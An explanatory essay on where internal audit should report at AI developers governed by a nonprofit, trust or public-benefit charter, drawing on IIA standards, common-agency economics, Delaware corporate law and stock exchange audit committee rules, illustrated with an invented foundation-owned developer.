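# Internal audit reporting in AI developers controlled by a nonprofit, a trust or a public-benefit charter

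## What internal audit does and why its reporting line matters

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work, and report the results to the people in charge. A control is any step that limits a risk, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment or approval to copy an AI model's weights. Internal auditors usually work for the organisation they examine, though some organisations hire an outside firm for part or all of the job. Either way, they should answer to the board of directors and stay independent of the managers whose work they check.

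Some AI developers have a second body above or beside the company's board of directors, so it is less obvious than at most companies where internal audit should report. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT. A trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Whoever sets up internal audit at such a company has to choose who receives its reports and who can hire and fire the person who writes them.

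### What auditors do

The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, divide internal audit work into engagements, which are single assignments with their own objectives and scope. The chief audit executive, who leads the function, identifies the organisation's largest risks and proposes a plan of engagements to the board. For each engagement, the auditors set criteria that describe how things should be, then use records and interviews to establish how things are. A gap between the two is a finding. The auditors weigh their findings together, reach a conclusion, agree on fixes with the managers responsible, and later check whether the managers made them.

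Suppose a developer's safety framework (its policy on the tests and safeguards that a model needs) requires a test of whether a new model can help with biological weapons before staff outside the research team may use it. The auditors take the last six models and compare the date of each test with the date those staff got access. They find that staff got access to two of the models before the test. This finding stands even if both models were harmless, because the control failed. The audit gives the board assurance, which is a conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something is as others have described it.

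Internal audit covers a company's risk management as a whole, unlike a financial audit, in which an outside accounting firm such as KPMG or EY checks the company's financial statements against an accounting standard. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) also warns that AI researchers use the term loosely, often calling any audit by a company's own staff "internal", regardless of what it examines or who reads the result. Schuett uses the term to mean a standing function that reports to the board.

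A safety evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, examines what a model can do. An internal auditor checks whether the company ran the right tests, whether people with a stake in the release interpreted the results, and whether anybody acted on them. The two roles partly overlap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible audits into model-level work on a model's behaviour and safeguards, system-level work on areas such as access controls and incident response, and governance-level work on who may approve a release or override an objection. Outside evaluators mostly cover the model. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides assurance on developers' governance, or on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

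### The three lines model

Compliance is harder to tell apart from internal audit, since compliance officers also work inside the company and check on colleagues. The usual way to separate them is the three lines model, which divides up risk work and, according to Schuett, has been adopted by most listed companies. The people who make and deliver the product are the first line, and they are responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk, security and compliance are the second line; they advise, monitor and challenge the product teams. Internal audit is the third line. Outside auditors and regulators add further assurance.

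The IIA accepts in its 2020 paper on the model that a chief risk officer or chief compliance officer may have a direct line to the board, which the law requires at some financial institutions. But it says these officers are "never fully independent from management", because their advice goes into management's decisions. A direct line to the board is therefore not enough to make someone an auditor. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's safety team belongs in the second line if it helps decide on releases, however often its head speaks to the directors.

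The IIA replaced that paper in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survived and that functional reporting to the board still supports the auditors' independence. *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by the risk-software vendor Protecht, also finds no material change, but criticises a companion statement for letting internal audit do work that risk teams commonly do. A young company short of experienced people may want one person to run both internal audit and risk management, which the IIA permits with safeguards. If the chief audit executive temporarily takes on risk management duties, an independent third party must provide assurance on that area during that time and for 12 months afterwards.

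### Two reporting lines

A chief audit executive normally has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the body that approves internal audit's charter, plan and budget, appoints and removes its head, and receives its results. The administrative line runs to an executive who handles day-to-day matters such as expenses and office support. IIA-Australia's *Chief Audit Executive Reporting Line* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the functional line runs to the audit committee through its chair and the administrative line runs to the chief executive. (The audit committee is a group of directors who oversee financial reporting, the outside auditor and usually internal audit.) The IIA prefers the chief executive to a lesser officer because the rank helps auditors challenge other managers. Reporting to the chief executive also avoids awkward situations, such as a head of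 audit having to audit a treasury run by the chief financial officer they report to.

A hypothetical case shows why the functional line has to bypass management. With a launch date approaching, a chief executive lets staff use a new model before the safety team has finished its tests, then tells the board that the tests are complete. An auditor sees from the access logs that staff used the model before testing was finished. If the chief audit executive reported only to the chief executive, the draft report would go first to the person it implicates, who could ask for milder wording, withhold the remaining logs, cut next year's audit budget or look for a new head of audit. The IIA lists pressure to change findings, restricted access to records and severe budget cuts as things that may impair independence.

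With a functional line to the board, the chief audit executive can take a finding to the directors in a meeting without executives present. The IIA's Standard 1.2 calls for this when a senior manager breaches the organisation's ethical expectations. The chief audit executive would normally tell management about a private talk with the board, but not if it concerns an executive's own impropriety. The chief executive can still handle administrative matters, such as approving the auditors' travel claims.

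The separation is incomplete even in the IIA's formal requirements. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, but the IIA requires it only to give senior management "input" on that person's pay and performance review. The chief executive in the example could therefore still hold down the auditor's bonus, unless the company's own rules let the board set the auditor's pay.

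### The case for internal audit at AI developers

The idea that frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) need internal audit goes back to a 2023 article by Schuett. The journal *Risk Analysis* accepted a later version. The main reason is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance by warning that its method is flawed.

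Schuett expects internal audit to catch poor risk management that would otherwise go unnoticed. A developer may never run some evaluations, or may let the people who built a model judge its results. Several safety frameworks contain a promise to pause if safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely costly, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview people and read the documents to check whether anyone is treating risk management as a formality.

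Internal audit would also give directors more information. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Schuett grants that it is difficult to tell what an internal audit function would have changed, which seems right. Audit reports might have given the directors better evidence, but the employee revolt and investor pressure that preceded Altman's return were a separate matter.

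The remaining benefit is that whistleblowers could go to internal audit. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, but whose boss wants to release it anyway, could report the concern to a team that is independent of management. Because that team is still inside the company, sensitive technical details would not have to leave. Schuett admits that internal auditors don't typically do this.

Schuett concedes that auditors annoy busy people and slow decisions down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors who found flaws in that work could have added weeks or months, which might have been worth it. He also concedes that senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so outside checks remain necessary. Results depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing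 and AI. Schuett suggests teaching auditors about AI and AI specialists about auditing. He thinks regulation will eventually have to play a part, because developers should not assess their own work.

Studies in other industries have associated internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. The association may arise because well-run firms are the ones that hire good auditors, and success at preventing fraud is weak evidence about catastrophic risks from AI. The argument for internal audit at AI developers therefore rests mostly on the reasoning about what directors can find out for themselves, which is plausible enough without the statistics.

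Later researchers have mostly assumed that internal audit is needed and focused on how to design it. Gomez and colleagues ask what it should cover, who should staff it, how often it should report and what information it may see. In their comparison, model-level audits give the most direct view of dangerous capabilities but become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance-level audits cost less and stay valid for longer. They see advantages in an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, an arrangement that lets the company give different people different degrees of access to its secrets. They also link internal audit to Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent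 body.

Adoption of internal audit is hard to judge from outside. Schuett, going by public information, thought that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, but that remark is now dated. Microsoft scores 50% on the internal audit criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its framework mentions "independent internal audit", but leaves unclear whether the auditors test the controls on frontier AI risk or only check that staff followed the procedure. In 2026, attention has gone largely to external auditors. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes independent auditors as a key part of plans to rein in frontier AI, but says the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In-house auditors would have the same difficulty evaluating models, but less difficulty auditing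 release approvals and reporting chains.

None of this addresses whether internal audit should report differently when a nonprofit or trust controls the developer. Schuett mentions OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust as innovative structures, but has internal audit report to "the board" as it would at any other company. Gomez and colleagues also assume that it reports to the board, and do not include the reporting line among their four design questions.

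### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Legal form partly determines who can remove whom. A board of directors governs a nonprofit corporation, which has no stockholders and must use any surplus for its own purposes rather than distribute it to the people who run it. In some nonprofits, members elect and remove the directors. Many nonprofits have no members, so the directors choose and remove one another. If the nonprofit is a charity, the state attorney general and the courts are the main outside check.

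A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. The form changes the directors' duties but not who can remove whom. As in any corporation, whoever holds the votes elects and removes the directors, and, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the directors select and oversee the chief executive.

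In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust document directs, normally for the benefit of particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead. A purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue careless trustees, so much depends on whom the trust document allows to replace a trustee or enforce the purpose. The trustees' power over a company comes from the property they hold, which in Anthropic's case is a special class of stock that carries votes for directors.

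A nonprofit or trust that elects a company's directors may be called its controlling body. It usually exercises control by replacing directors rather than by dismissing the chief executive directly.

### The company board, the controlling body, or both

Stokel-Walker asks who gets to say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission at Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026. Whoever has that power can use it only on matters they know about, so it matters who receives internal audit's reports. The IIA's Standards do not settle whether internal audit should answer to the company board, to the controlling body, or to each on different matters, because the IIA's definition of "board" allows for more than one governing body.

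The first reason for internal audit to report to the company board is that the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can order managers to fix what the auditors found. If a report went only to trustees or a foundation, they would have to take it to the company's directors before much could change.

For the controlling body, the first reason is the information problem Schuett describes, one level up. Trustees and foundation directors have to judge the company's directors, and they too depend on what the company tells them. Suppose that in the invented case the directors had known about the early access and kept quiet. Under Standard 1.2, a concern about the board's chair goes to the entire board and no higher. An ordinary company has no standing body above its board, but these companies do.

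It makes sense to divide the work between the board and the controlling body because they are responsible for different things. An error in how the company books revenue concerns the directors and stockholders, but a broken safety commitment affects the mission that the controlling body exists to protect, so that body may want to hear about it directly from the auditors.

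## How to find the body that counts as the board

Internal audit is supposed to answer to "the board", so a developer with a controlling body has to work out which body that means. The glossary of the Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, gives the profession's definition.

### The glossary definition

The IIA defines the board as the "highest-level body charged with governance". Its examples include company boards, audit committees, trustees, elected or politically appointed officials, and any other body with authority over the relevant governance functions. If an organisation has more than one governing body, the board is the "body or bodies authorized" to give internal audit its authority, role and responsibilities. If an organisation has no such body, the board is whoever acts as its highest governing body, which may be the head of the organisation.

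In an organisation with several governing bodies, the body or bodies that have been authorised count as the board, whatever their rank. A controlling nonprofit or trust can therefore count as the board, but not just because it is at the top, and two bodies can share the role. "Highest-level" seems to point to the nonprofit or trust, but the list of examples includes an audit committee, which ranks below the full board that appoints it.

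The IIA traces internal audit's authority to its direct reporting relationship with the board, then identifies the board as the body authorised to grant that authority. This definition is nearly circular, and it leaves open who authorises that body. Identifying the board therefore requires reading the organisation's legal documents, such as its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and any trust agreement.

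The boundary of "an organization" is also unclear. If a nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary are one organisation, the nonprofit's directors are one of its governing bodies. If the company is a separate organisation, the nonprofit is a stockholder, and sending it an audit report means releasing the report outside the organisation. Under Standard 11.3, the chief audit executive must take advice from lawyers or senior management, as required, before releasing final results outside the organisation. On this narrower reading, the auditor may have to consult executives criticised in the report before sending it to the controlling body.

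Earlier definitions of the board were more specific. The Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) *Glossary Comparison* (2024) reprints the 2017 definition, under which the board was the highest governing body charged with directing or overseeing the organisation and holding senior management accountable. A company board that hires and fires the chief executive would probably have counted under that wording. In its 2023 draft, the IIA proposed that where there were several governing bodies, the "nonexecutive/supervisory board" would count. That suits a German company, where a management board runs the business and a supervisory board oversees it, but it would not have helped much at a developer whose controlling body and company board both consist mainly of outsiders. Some commenters thought the draft did not fit every country's governance structures. The IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting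 and Public Comment Processes* (2024) explains that the standard-setters added text to make the definition more inclusive, though the result is less specific about which body counts as the board in each structure.

For unusual structures, including multi-tiered ones, the IIA says the chief audit executive "should" document which governing structure internal audit reports to and how it fits the definition of a board. In the Standards, "should" marks a preferred practice, not a requirement.

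The pages on the public sector come closest to giving guidance on a controlling body. Public-sector auditors often have elected officials above the board that oversees them. The auditors should avoid taking direction from those officials without first consulting the board and senior management, unless the officials have direct oversight responsibilities. The same default seems sensible for trustees and foundation directors, who should not instruct the auditors simply because they rank above the board. The company can explicitly give them that right.

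### The powers of the board

The definition depends on authority, so finding the board means finding who holds the powers a board should have under Principles 6 to 8 of the Standards. These include the powers that make up the functional line, which cover the charter, the audit plan, the budget, and the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. The board also approves the resource plan and internal audit's mandate, which is its authority, role and responsibilities as recorded in the charter. Under Standard 7.1, the board should insist that the chief audit executive ranks high enough to work without interference. The board only advises on the chief audit executive's pay and performance review.

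The board also receives audit results. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that internal audit is independent or explain what has compromised its independence. The board and the chief audit executive should meet without management at least annually, and the IIA regards quarterly meetings as leading practice. If the chief audit executive and management disagree over an audit's scope or findings in a way that could hamper the auditors' work, the board hears the facts and considers whether to intervene.

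The board also oversees the quality of internal audit. An outside assessor must review the function at least every five years, and the board should require the assessor to send it the complete results directly. People from a parent organisation do not count as independent assessors, so a nonprofit could not use its own staff to assess its subsidiary's auditors.

None of this binds a board as a statute would. In the 2023 draft these were requirements on boards, and respondents objected that auditors cannot control what their boards do. Of the 205 people who answered the survey question on Principle 6, 34% disagreed with it, one of the highest levels of disagreement for any principle. The Institute of Internal Auditors then turned the requirements into "essential conditions". A chief audit executive can agree with the board and senior management to do without one of these conditions, but must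 record the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. The budget requirement now falls on the chief audit executive, who must *seek* the board's approval, because auditors do not control which body approves the money.

A company can therefore divide the powers between two bodies and still conform. The risk is that neither body exercises one of the powers, for example because each assumes the other has looked at the audit budget.

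### A table and four questions

A table with a column for each governing body and a row for each power is a simple way to catch lost powers. Receiving results needs two rows, because findings about managers and findings about directors should go to different readers. There are four questions to answer for each cell.

- Can this body lawfully grant or exercise the power? The answer comes from the company's legal documents and from the law on what a board may delegate. If it is no, the other questions do not matter until somebody amends the documents.
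- Is the body independent of management? It helps to count the members who are executives, who used to be, or who owe their seats to the chief executive. It also matters whether the same people sit on both bodies. If they do, the table has two columns but the company has only one set of readers.
- Does it have the time and knowledge to use the power? Approving an audit plan means judging whether the auditors have picked the right risks, which is hard for part-time trustees who meet four times a year and have no staff. Access counts too, since a body without permission to see security-sensitive material cannot assess a finding about it.
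- Can it act on a finding? Standard 15.1 requires the chief audit executive to send final results to people who can make sure they receive due consideration. A body that can order a fix or dismiss the person responsible clearly qualifies. One that can only write a worried letter does not.

A foundation that fails these tests for lack of time or knowledge has the easiest problem to fix, since it can hire an adviser or meet more often. Lack of independence is much harder to fix because the people who would have to fix it are themselves compromised.

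Some rows matter more than others. The power to remove the chief audit executive affects everything else, because an auditor who fears dismissal will be careful about what goes into a report, whoever receives it. The functional reporting line should normally go to the body that passes all four tests on removal, plan and budget. The other body can hold any powers the first cannot properly exercise.

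### An invented example

Suppose the Halden Foundation, a nonprofit, owns all the voting stock of Halden AI, a for-profit developer. The foundation's board has five unpaid directors, none of whom works for the company. They meet quarterly, employ one part-time lawyer and know little about computer security. They can elect and remove the company's directors, but the company's certificate of incorporation leaves hiring, budgets and contracts to the company board.

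Halden AI's board has seven members, including the chief executive and the head of research. Its audit committee consists of three outside directors, among them a former bank auditor and a security engineer, and meets eight times a year. The full board has delegated oversight of internal audit to this committee.

| Power | Halden AI's audit committee | Halden Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mandate and charter | Passes | No legal power, except by replacing company directors |
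| Approve plan and budget | Passes | No legal power, and too little time |
| Appoint and remove the chief audit executive | Passes | No legal power at present; an amended certificate could give it a veto |
| Give input on pay and performance | Passes | Sees too little of the work |
| Receive findings about managers | Passes; the full board can dismiss the chief executive | Independent, but slow to act |
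| Receive findings about directors | Fails on independence | Independent and can remove directors, but needs expert help |
| Meet the auditor without management | Passes | Passes, if the company agrees |
| Intervene in disputes with management | Passes | Cannot give managers orders |

The audit committee gets the functional line easily. Its one failure is on findings about directors, and it is serious.

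Suppose Halden AI has promised to keep the weights of its strongest model only in data centres that have passed a security review, but then signs a contract that requires moving them to an unreviewed site. Two of the three committee members voted for the contract. The chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted too much risk, fails to resolve the matter with the chief executive and takes it to the committee, as Standard 11.5 requires. The committee accepts the risk.

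Under the Standards, the auditor has no further duty after raising the concern with the board. The board decides how to address it, and resolving the risk is not the auditor's job. The foundation could replace the directors who broke the promise, but it has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

Giving the foundation the whole functional reporting line would not be a good answer either. Its directors might not see the report until their next quarterly meeting, and they would struggle to judge how bad the unreviewed site was. Even if they were alarmed, they could stop the transfer only by persuading or replacing the company's directors, and by then the weights would probably have moved.

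Each body therefore passes part of the test. Economists have a well-developed argument against the obvious solution, which is to have the auditor report to both.

### The case against two masters

In economics, a principal is someone who wants a job done and an agent is the person who does it. The principal can't fully observe the agent's work, so they have to rely on rewards tied to results. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extends this model to several principals who share one agent. Its example from inside a firm is a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the financial vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay. A chief audit executive who answers to two boards is in a similar position.

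In the model, each principal independently offers the agent payments that depend on the outcome. The agent looks at the total on offer and chooses an action that nobody else can see. The action determines how likely each outcome is, and everyone then observes the outcome. Principals don't care about the risk in their own payoffs, and each can undo the others' incentives by adjusting its own offer.

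Whatever action the agent ends up taking, the principals between them pay the least that would induce it. The trouble is that it is often the wrong action. Take the case where the agent chooses how hard to work, and write N(e) for the principals' joint payoff from effort e after paying for it. If they cooperated, they would encourage more effort until N stopped rising, at N′(e) = 0. When J principals act separately, effort settles where

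N′(e) = (J − 1) × m,

where m is the expected extra pay needed to get slightly more effort. For an agent who dislikes risk, and whose pay has to vary more with results to induce more effort, m is positive. N is then still rising at the point where effort settles, so all the principals together would gain from a bit more work. With a single principal, J − 1 is zero and the problem disappears.

The reason is free-riding. Each principal weighs only its share of the joint gain against the full cost of the extra pay. Suppose more thorough auditing would be worth 6 to each of two boards and would require 8 in extra pay. It is worth doing because the joint gain is 12, but a board acting alone would pay 8 to gain 6.

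Separate principals can still achieve as much as cooperating ones if the agent is indifferent to risk, has no preference among the possible actions, or already prefers what the principals jointly want. A conscientious auditor might sometimes meet the last condition.

Later work added disagreement over what the agent should spend time on. Economists have used common agency to explain weak incentives in public bodies, where several principals with different goals offer rewards that partly cancel out. An early reference is Dixit (1997), *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*. *Incentives in Common Agency* considers an agent who divides hidden effort among several tasks while the principals disagree about the best division. Economic theory had treated both multiple tasks and disagreement among principals as major obstacles to strong incentives. The paper proposes a contingent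 monitoring scheme that can ease both at once if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as the agent gets richer, but it would be unwise to design an audit department around that condition.

The conflict over tasks fits internal audit best. Halden AI's directors may want the auditors to spend the spring on revenue controls before a stock market listing, while the foundation wants them to examine model security. The auditors' hours are limited, so if both bodies can give orders, the chief audit executive may do half of each job or favour whichever body has more say over the next contract. Managers could also exploit the confusion by telling each body that the other is handling the matter.

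Much of the rest of the common agency model fits less well. It assumes that principals influence the agent through pay that depends on outcomes, but a company should not pay an auditor for finding problems or for finding none. It also assumes that the principals act independently, whereas a foundation that elects the company's directors can make them agree on a common plan. Bernheim and Whinston treat the stockholders of a listed company as a single principal, even when they disagree, because they have a procedure for deciding managers' pay collectively. By that reasoning, two boards with an agreed procedure for setting the auditor's plan and pay need not create a common agency problem.

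One of their remedies supports the same conclusion. The principals can make their offers to an intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. An audit committee with members from both bodies would be a rough equivalent. In the model, this works only if the principals can't deal with the agent directly. For an auditor, that should mean receiving no private instructions or promises of reward from either body, though both could still read the reports.

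The biggest mismatch between the model and Halden AI is that every principal in the model sees the outcome, while the foundation's problem is that it doesn't. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how much it is worth to inform a second body.

### The case against a single recipient

The objection to the economists' argument is that a single recipient can suppress a finding. Auditors under pressure from managers can go to the board, but the IIA offers no similar recourse when the board itself doesn't want to hear a finding. That may be unavoidable at an ordinary company, where the auditor can hardly write to all the stockholders, but a controlling body is small enough for the auditor to write to.

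The argument for sending audit reports to a second body is structural. Nobody seems to have measured how often boards bury audit findings, or whether a second recipient makes them less likely to. If, for illustration, each of two bodies would bury an embarrassing report one time in ten, and they acted independently, both would bury it one time in a hundred. But a foundation that chose the company's directors may trust them too much or depend on the company for income, so the real improvement would be smaller. If the same people sit on both bodies, there may be no improvement.

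Sending the report to the foundation as well has drawbacks. Each extra copy of a report on weaknesses in model security makes a leak more likely, and directors may speak less freely to auditors who also report to the foundation. The Standards allow different versions of a final report for different audiences, so the foundation could receive one without the technical details. The chief audit executive should decide what to leave out. If managers or the company's lawyers do the editing, they can still suppress findings by calling them confidential.

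The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different rows of the table. The economists worry about who directs and rewards the auditor through the plan, the budget, pay and dismissal. The concern about suppression is who receives results and who can speak to the auditor in private. A company can let one body direct and reward the auditor and still send certain findings to two bodies.

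At Halden AI, the audit committee would approve the audit plan and budget. The foundation could request an audit but not order one, and it would be entitled to written reasons if the committee refused. Findings about directors' conduct, or about promises the company made to the foundation, would go to both bodies at the same time. The audit charter would have to define these categories, and the chief audit executive would decide which findings belong in them. If the committee decided instead, the directors in the data-centre case could classify the finding as routine.

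Dismissal is difficult to assign because a committee that can fire the head of audit on its own can punish them for reporting to the foundation. A foundation veto over removal would prevent that, if the company's certificate of incorporation provided for one, but it would also make it harder to remove a head of audit who is bad at the job. A time limit would help. The committee would give its reasons, and the removal would go ahead unless the foundation objected within, say, 30 days. The foundation's directors would need to hear from the head of audit in private before deciding, and if they meet quarterly, they would have to be willing to hold an extra meeting.

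## What company, securities and AI law already settle

At Halden AI, the audit committee would direct internal audit, while the foundation would receive some findings directly and could object to the dismissal of the head of audit. Whether a company may do this depends first on corporate law, which for OpenAI Group and Anthropic, as for most large US companies, is Delaware's. Securities law adds requirements once a company lists its shares, and AI law has begun to cover who should check a developer's safety work.

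### The board's power to manage

Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board directs its business unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate is the founding document that a company files with the state, and changing it normally takes votes of both the board and the stockholders. If the certificate gives some of the board's power to another person, that person also takes on the matching duties of loyalty and care. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

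None of these laws stops a board from having its internal auditors send a report to someone other than the board. The directors must believe in good faith that doing so serves the company, which is easy to defend when the recipient elects them. The board can authorize the reporting through a resolution or an audit charter it approves. But it can repeal a resolution as easily as it passed it, and it will be most tempted to do so when the auditors have found something wrong with the board.

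A contract is harder to undo. In 2024 the legislature amended the *Powers* subchapter of the Delaware Code to expressly allow corporations to contract with stockholders about how the company will act. It did so after the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, struck down much of an agreement that gave an investment bank's founder vetoes over board decisions. Halden AI could now promise to give the foundation copies of specified findings and 30 days' notice before dismissing the head of audit. The contract can't do anything that the certificate could not lawfully do.

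Letting the foundation hire and fire the head of audit outright is a bigger step, and a bylaw may not be enough to do it. The statute lets a company's bylaws say how it chooses its officers, but in *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Court of Chancery refused to enforce a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, because it interfered too much with the board's management of the company. A controlling body that wants this power should get it into the certificate of incorporation, where section 141(a) allows exceptions to the rule that the board manages the company.

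Committee seats are more restricted, because section 141(c) requires every member of a board committee to be a director of the company. A foundation officer who is not a company director may attend as a guest but can't be a member. The joint audit committee implied by the economists' model is therefore possible only if everyone on it also sits on the company's board. A certificate could perhaps create another body with mixed membership, but it would not be a board committee, which matters once the company is listed.

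If the directors mishandle a finding, the controlling body's main recourse is to remove them. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove directors with or without cause, though where one class of stock elects certain directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. If the board has staggered terms, stockholders can remove directors only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise, and a poor response to an audit report may not be cause.

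### What a stockholder may inspect

A controlling body with no contract can use section 220 of the Delaware statute, which lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. A trust that holds a single special share has this right because it is a stockholder. The legislature narrowed the right in March 2025. A stockholder now has to describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records have to relate specifically to the purpose.

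The amended section also lists what counts as books and records, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that a board or committee received in connection with an action it took. To get anything else, such as email, the stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

An audit report that the committee used to decide whether to delay a launch is probably on the list. A report that the committee merely noted may not be, and the auditors' working papers almost certainly aren't. Timing is at least as big a problem, because the stockholder must first know that there is something to ask for, and the company then has five business days to respond before the stockholder can go to court. In the data-centre case, Halden Foundation had no reason to suspect anything. Inspection can help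 reconstruct a failure afterwards, but it is a poor substitute for receiving the report.

Any director has a broader right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, so someone who sat on both of Halden's boards could read every audit report. It is less clear whether that person could then share them with the foundation. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as its designated director when everyone understands that the director represents the stockholder. Settling the point in writing would be better than relying on such an understanding.

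### The duty to oversee risk

In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and said directors break it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both involve bad faith, so directors who honestly do a mediocre job are usually not liable. Acting in bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, and the company's certificate of incorporation can't shield directors from damages for that.

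Claims of this kind nearly always failed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders proceed with a strong one. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must report on it, and its minutes showed no sign that it had heard of the warnings. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court found that insufficient, because food safety was "mission critical" and the board had made no effort of its own to monitor it.

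The reasoning extends easily to model safety at a company whose main product is a frontier model, though no Delaware court seems to have applied it there yet. One obstacle is that courts enforce the duty mostly where a company has broken the law, and are reluctant to second-guess directors on business risk. A few years ago, a developer's decision to skip voluntary safety tests might have counted as a business risk. California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a test they committed to in a framework can be unlawful.

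*Caremark* does not require internal audit, but internal audit is an obvious way to meet the duty. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A board that let its auditors report only to a foundation would give up that protection and be less likely to learn of problems. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe oversight duties too, including a duty to report red flags upward. An audit charter that told the chief audit executive to bypass the board would conflict with that duty and might expose the executive to liability.

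Internal audit at an unlisted Delaware company may therefore lawfully report to a body outside the company board. The board's permission is enough to send that body copies of findings. The certificate of incorporation could go further and transfer to it power over the audit plan, the budget and the head of audit. In either case, the directors should still receive what they need for their own oversight, so the outside body should not be the only recipient. A foundation should think hard before asking for the larger powers, since it would take on the duties attached to them.

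### Audit committees at listed companies

Listing on a stock exchange removes some of this freedom. Rule 10A-3 in the Code of Federal Regulations, titled *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, requires exchanges to bar companies that lack an audit committee that meets its requirements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote the rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Every committee member must sit on the listed company's own board and be independent of the company. A member can't accept consulting or advisory fees from the company or be an affiliate, which means someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

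The audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It sets up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them.

A nonprofit that elects most of a company's directors is very likely an affiliate, which bars its executives from the company's audit committee. But the rule makes an exception for a person who sits on the boards of both the company and an affiliate, takes only ordinary directors' fees from each and otherwise meets the independence test for both. A Halden Foundation director could therefore join Halden AI's board and its audit committee.

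The exception fits a trust less well, because it refers to an affiliate's "board of directors" and a trust has trustees. The rule's safe harbour treats holders of 10% or less of any class of voting stock as not being in control, so it does not cover a trust that holds the only share of a special class. A company that wanted a trustee on its audit committee should ask the SEC first, because the SEC can exempt particular relationships.

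Rule 10A-3 does not mention internal audit, so in principle a listed company could have its outside auditor report to the audit committee and its internal auditors report to trustees. This would be a bad idea because the outside auditor may have to repeat internal audit's work if the audit committee has no say over internal audit. Under US auditing standards, outside auditors deciding how far to rely on internal auditors' work should consider whether internal audit has direct access to the board or audit committee, and whether those bodies oversee the hiring and firing of its head.

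A company with a controlling body often qualifies as a "controlled company", which lets it skip some of the stock exchanges' governance rules. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) applies the term where one individual, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company has the equivalent status under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee, according to guidance on Nasdaq's rules from the law firm Perkins Coie. If the company uses every exemption, the audit committee may be the only independent group on the board, so it matters more that internal audit reports to it.

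Newly listed companies get time to assemble an audit committee. A Nasdaq amendment described by the SEC requires one member at the listing date, two within 90 days and three within a year. Under Rule 10A-3, all but one of the members may fail the independence test for the first 90 days, and a minority may fail it for the first year. A company could therefore have only one independent person on the committee that receives audit findings for its first three months. A right for the auditors to contact the controlling body directly would be especially useful during that period.

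### When reports on financial controls begin

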